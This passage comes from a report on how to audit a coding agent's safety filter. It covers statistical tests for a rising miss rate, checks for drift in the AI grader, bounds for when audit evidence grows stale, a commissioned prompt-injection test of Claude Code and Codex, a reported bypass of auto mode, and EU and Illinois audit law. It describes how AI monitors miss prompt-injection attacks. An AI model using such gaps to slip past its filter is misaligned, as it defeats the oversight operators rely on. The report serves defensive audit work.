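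If the filter misses 8 of the first 30 cases, the score is 2.5⁸ × (5/6)²², or about 28, and the auditor should investigate. If it misses the expected 3, the score is 0.11. The multipliers are suited to detecting a rise in the miss rate to 25%, which would usually take 30 to 40 cases.

The test takes longer to detect a decline if the filter has first worked well for a long time. After 200 cases with the expected 20 misses, the score is about one two-millionth, and a rise in the miss rate to 25% would take about 190 cases to detect. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which monitors a safety classifier, measures each counter from its lowest point so far, so that good months can't offset later bad ones. But such a counter will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the auditor has to decide how many to tolerate.

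When the labels come from an AI grader, an alarm may also mean that the grader has changed. Li therefore has the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of items with human labels. The audited system cannot affect these items, so any shift in their scores must come from the grader. If the alarm on this set goes off before the main alarm, or soon after it, the method attributes the main alarm to the grader. It did so in all 60 runs in which another model silently replaced the grader, and in 110 of 120 runs in which the grader received stricter instructions.

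Li's graders scored chat answers and summaries, and they may behave differently with permission decisions, but one result probably carries over. When quality fell slightly on a single topic, separate tests for each topic detected the drop, but a test on the combined data never did. A combined test could likewise miss a filter that became worse only at judging database commands.

### When audit evidence becomes too old

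Audit evidence gradually becomes less reliable, even if no alarm goes off. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a rule for payments that accounts for this. A model gives each payment a fraud score, and the system may approve low-scoring payments automatically only while recent audits support it. Otherwise, people review them. In the main example, the audits cover a random 10% of payments, and each result arrives three days after the payment.

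The system may approve payments below a given score if

upper bound on the fraud rate + L × average age of the audits ≤ limit

The upper bound depends on the number of audits, n, and the number that found fraud, k. It is the largest rate p for which

n × kl(k/n ‖ p) = ln(1/δ), where kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The quantity kl grows as the observed rate q moves away from p. If the true rate were p, the chance of observing a rate as low as q would be at most e^(−n × kl). The bound therefore excludes any rate that would make the audit results less likely than δ.

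In Deng's worked example, 85 of 6,643 audits (1.28%) found fraud. The upper bound on the fraud rate is 1.906%, just under the limit of 2%. A single check at 95% confidence would give a bound of about 1.65%, but the system needs a stricter one because it tests 40 possible score thresholds for approval, as well as others for blocking, and repeats these tests every day. If it divides a total error allowance of 5% among all the tests, each approval threshold's share (δ) is 0.038% on the first day, which reproduces the 1.906% bound. That day, the system sent 490 payments to people and approved 2,777, of which 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

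The audits were 15.21 days old on average. L is the organisation's assumption about how much the fraud rate could rise per day. The example sets L to zero, so age makes no difference. If L were 0.005 percentage points a day, age would add 0.076 points, and the total of 1.982% would still be acceptable. But if auditing then stopped, the total would pass 2% within four days. If L were 0.01, the total would be 2.06%, and the system couldn't approve payments up to this score.

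Collecting audits over a longer period lowers the bound but raises their average age, so it helps only up to a point. Across the whole test period, the system handled 84.4% of payments automatically when L was zero, 71.1% when it was 0.01, 5.4% when it was 0.05 and none when it was 0.1.

L, the assumed maximum rate at which the risk can change, is hard to choose. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything useful about today's risk without some such assumption, and the available history was too sparse to settle the value. Setting L too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. In simulations where the true risk was slightly above the limit, the rule wrongly allowed automation in up to 4% of runs with the correct L, 61% with half the correct value and nearly 100% with zero.

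Auditing more payments can reduce the total number that people must review. With 5% of payments audited, people had to review 27.0% of all payments, because the evidence supported less automation. That share fell to 23.2% with 10% audited, but rose to 37.6% with 30% audited. Deng simulated the audits on public datasets, so these figures don't show how the framework would work in a real fraud department.

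A coding filter would need far more evidence. If the limit were 1 harmful approval in 10,000 and δ were the same, an audit would require about 79,000 reviews even if it found no harmful approvals. The framework also assumes a fixed scoring model and describes change as a gradual rise, whereas replacing a filter's model can make it worse suddenly. An auditor should therefore not rely on evidence from an earlier version, however recent it is.

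### Who should carry out the audit?

| Auditor | Access | Incentive | Published on coding filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Potentially everything, including the filter's exact input | Wants to fix faults, but also to sell the product | Most of the existing error rates |
| A firm the developer commissions | Whatever the developer provides | May want more work from the same client | Attack tests, partly through the developer's announcements |
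| An organisation using the filter | Its own sessions, servers and staff | Suffers the damage, but may not want to publicise it | Little beyond denial counts |
| A public body | Depends on its legal powers | Has nothing to sell, but has other priorities | Tests of agents, but no known audit of a coding filter in use |

Developers are best placed to run frequent checks because they know when the model or the rules change, but they also choose which results to release. Anthropic published its August studies in an article explaining why auto mode was becoming the default. The article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

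Unlike other auditors, an organisation that uses the filter can ask the user what "old branches" meant. It can also compare the filter's decisions with its own servers' records. But it may not receive the filter's input or model version, and customers have published very little so far. Anthropic names Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies that run auto mode by default, but the only figure it gives on the filter's decisions at these companies is the share of Gusto's sessions with a denial.

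Public bodies can have the strongest access where the law provides it. The US health department's watchdog, for example, drew its own sample from a full list of insurers' denials. For coding agents, public bodies have mostly published tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* (2026) is an open set of 45 coding tasks, 35 of which contain planted instructions. It tests whether an agent follows those instructions, but provides little evidence about a particular filter's decisions in use.

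MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an outside evaluator, AVERI, a nonprofit institute that takes no cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's internal parameters from AVERI. An auditor could use the same method to test a filter on secret planted cases. The separation wasn't perfect, because AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services helped to verify the environment. Google received the results in confidence, and neither side published a score.

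AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies under audit "can pay but not select" their auditor. For a filter, the contract should also let the auditor draw the sample and publish the error rates without the developer's approval.

### A commissioned comparison of Claude Code and Codex

Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test shows both the value and the limits of a paid audit. No attack succeeded against auto mode, but some succeeded against Codex. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that it didn't see the 72 scenarios in advance and that both products used the same browser connection. It also reports that Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude.

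Trajectory Labs built that connection itself, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model rather than of every safeguard a user might have. The 720 attempts against each Claude model consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times. By the rule of three, zero successes would give an upper limit on the success rate of 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4.2% if each scenario were counted only once.

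The test used the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which "could change the results". The comparison with Codex was therefore already out of date when it was published. Claude Code has since reached at least version 2.1.283, so the Claude Code results also come from an outdated version.

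New attacks can make such a result out of date even without a new version. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. Both figures could be accurate, because the 80% is for one attack and the zero is for 72 others.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs. A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*), and a similar minimum applies to organisations that use the systems and control the logs (datenschutz notizen, *AI logging under the EU AI Act*).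 Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* summarises as a duty to actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

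A log could meet these rules and still be of little use to an auditor. Article 12 lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. Those systems must log input data only when a search produces a match, so an auditor couldn't use the required records to find people the system failed to recognise.

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the fields in the stand-alone category. An ordinary coding agent's filter isn't on that list. A "safety component" is high-risk only in the settings the Act covers, such as regulated products or critical infrastructure. The European Union's amended text defines the term partly as something intended to prevent risks to the health and safety of persons or property, which might describe a filter. A filter that guards an agent controlling a power grid could qualify as high-risk, but one that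 guards a website's code probably wouldn't.

The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with filter errors. Most online platforms must report at least once a year on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new Illinois law to this regime. The EU rules concern what users post on platforms, so they don't apply to a filter that judges a coding agent's commands.

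Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to MINT Lab, the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and they must publish a summary of the audit. Auditors must have suitable experience and no conflicts of interest and, according to DLA Piper (2026), must receive all the materials they need.

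According to Wilson Sonsini, the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. A version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defines that framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* includes risks from a developer's internal use of its models. An auditor might therefore examine a filter that the developer relies on to contain its own agents. The audit would almost certainly not cover a wrongly deleted branch at a customer's company.

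California and New York had no comparable audit requirement in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but it wouldn't require any company to hire one. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill under which the government would license organisations that audit developers of large frontier models.

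None of these laws clearly requires anyone to measure the miss rate of an ordinary coding agent's filter, so a customer who wants that figure has to negotiate for it. The most useful terms would be notice before the filter's model or rules change, access to its exact input, and the right to replay planted cases against each new version.
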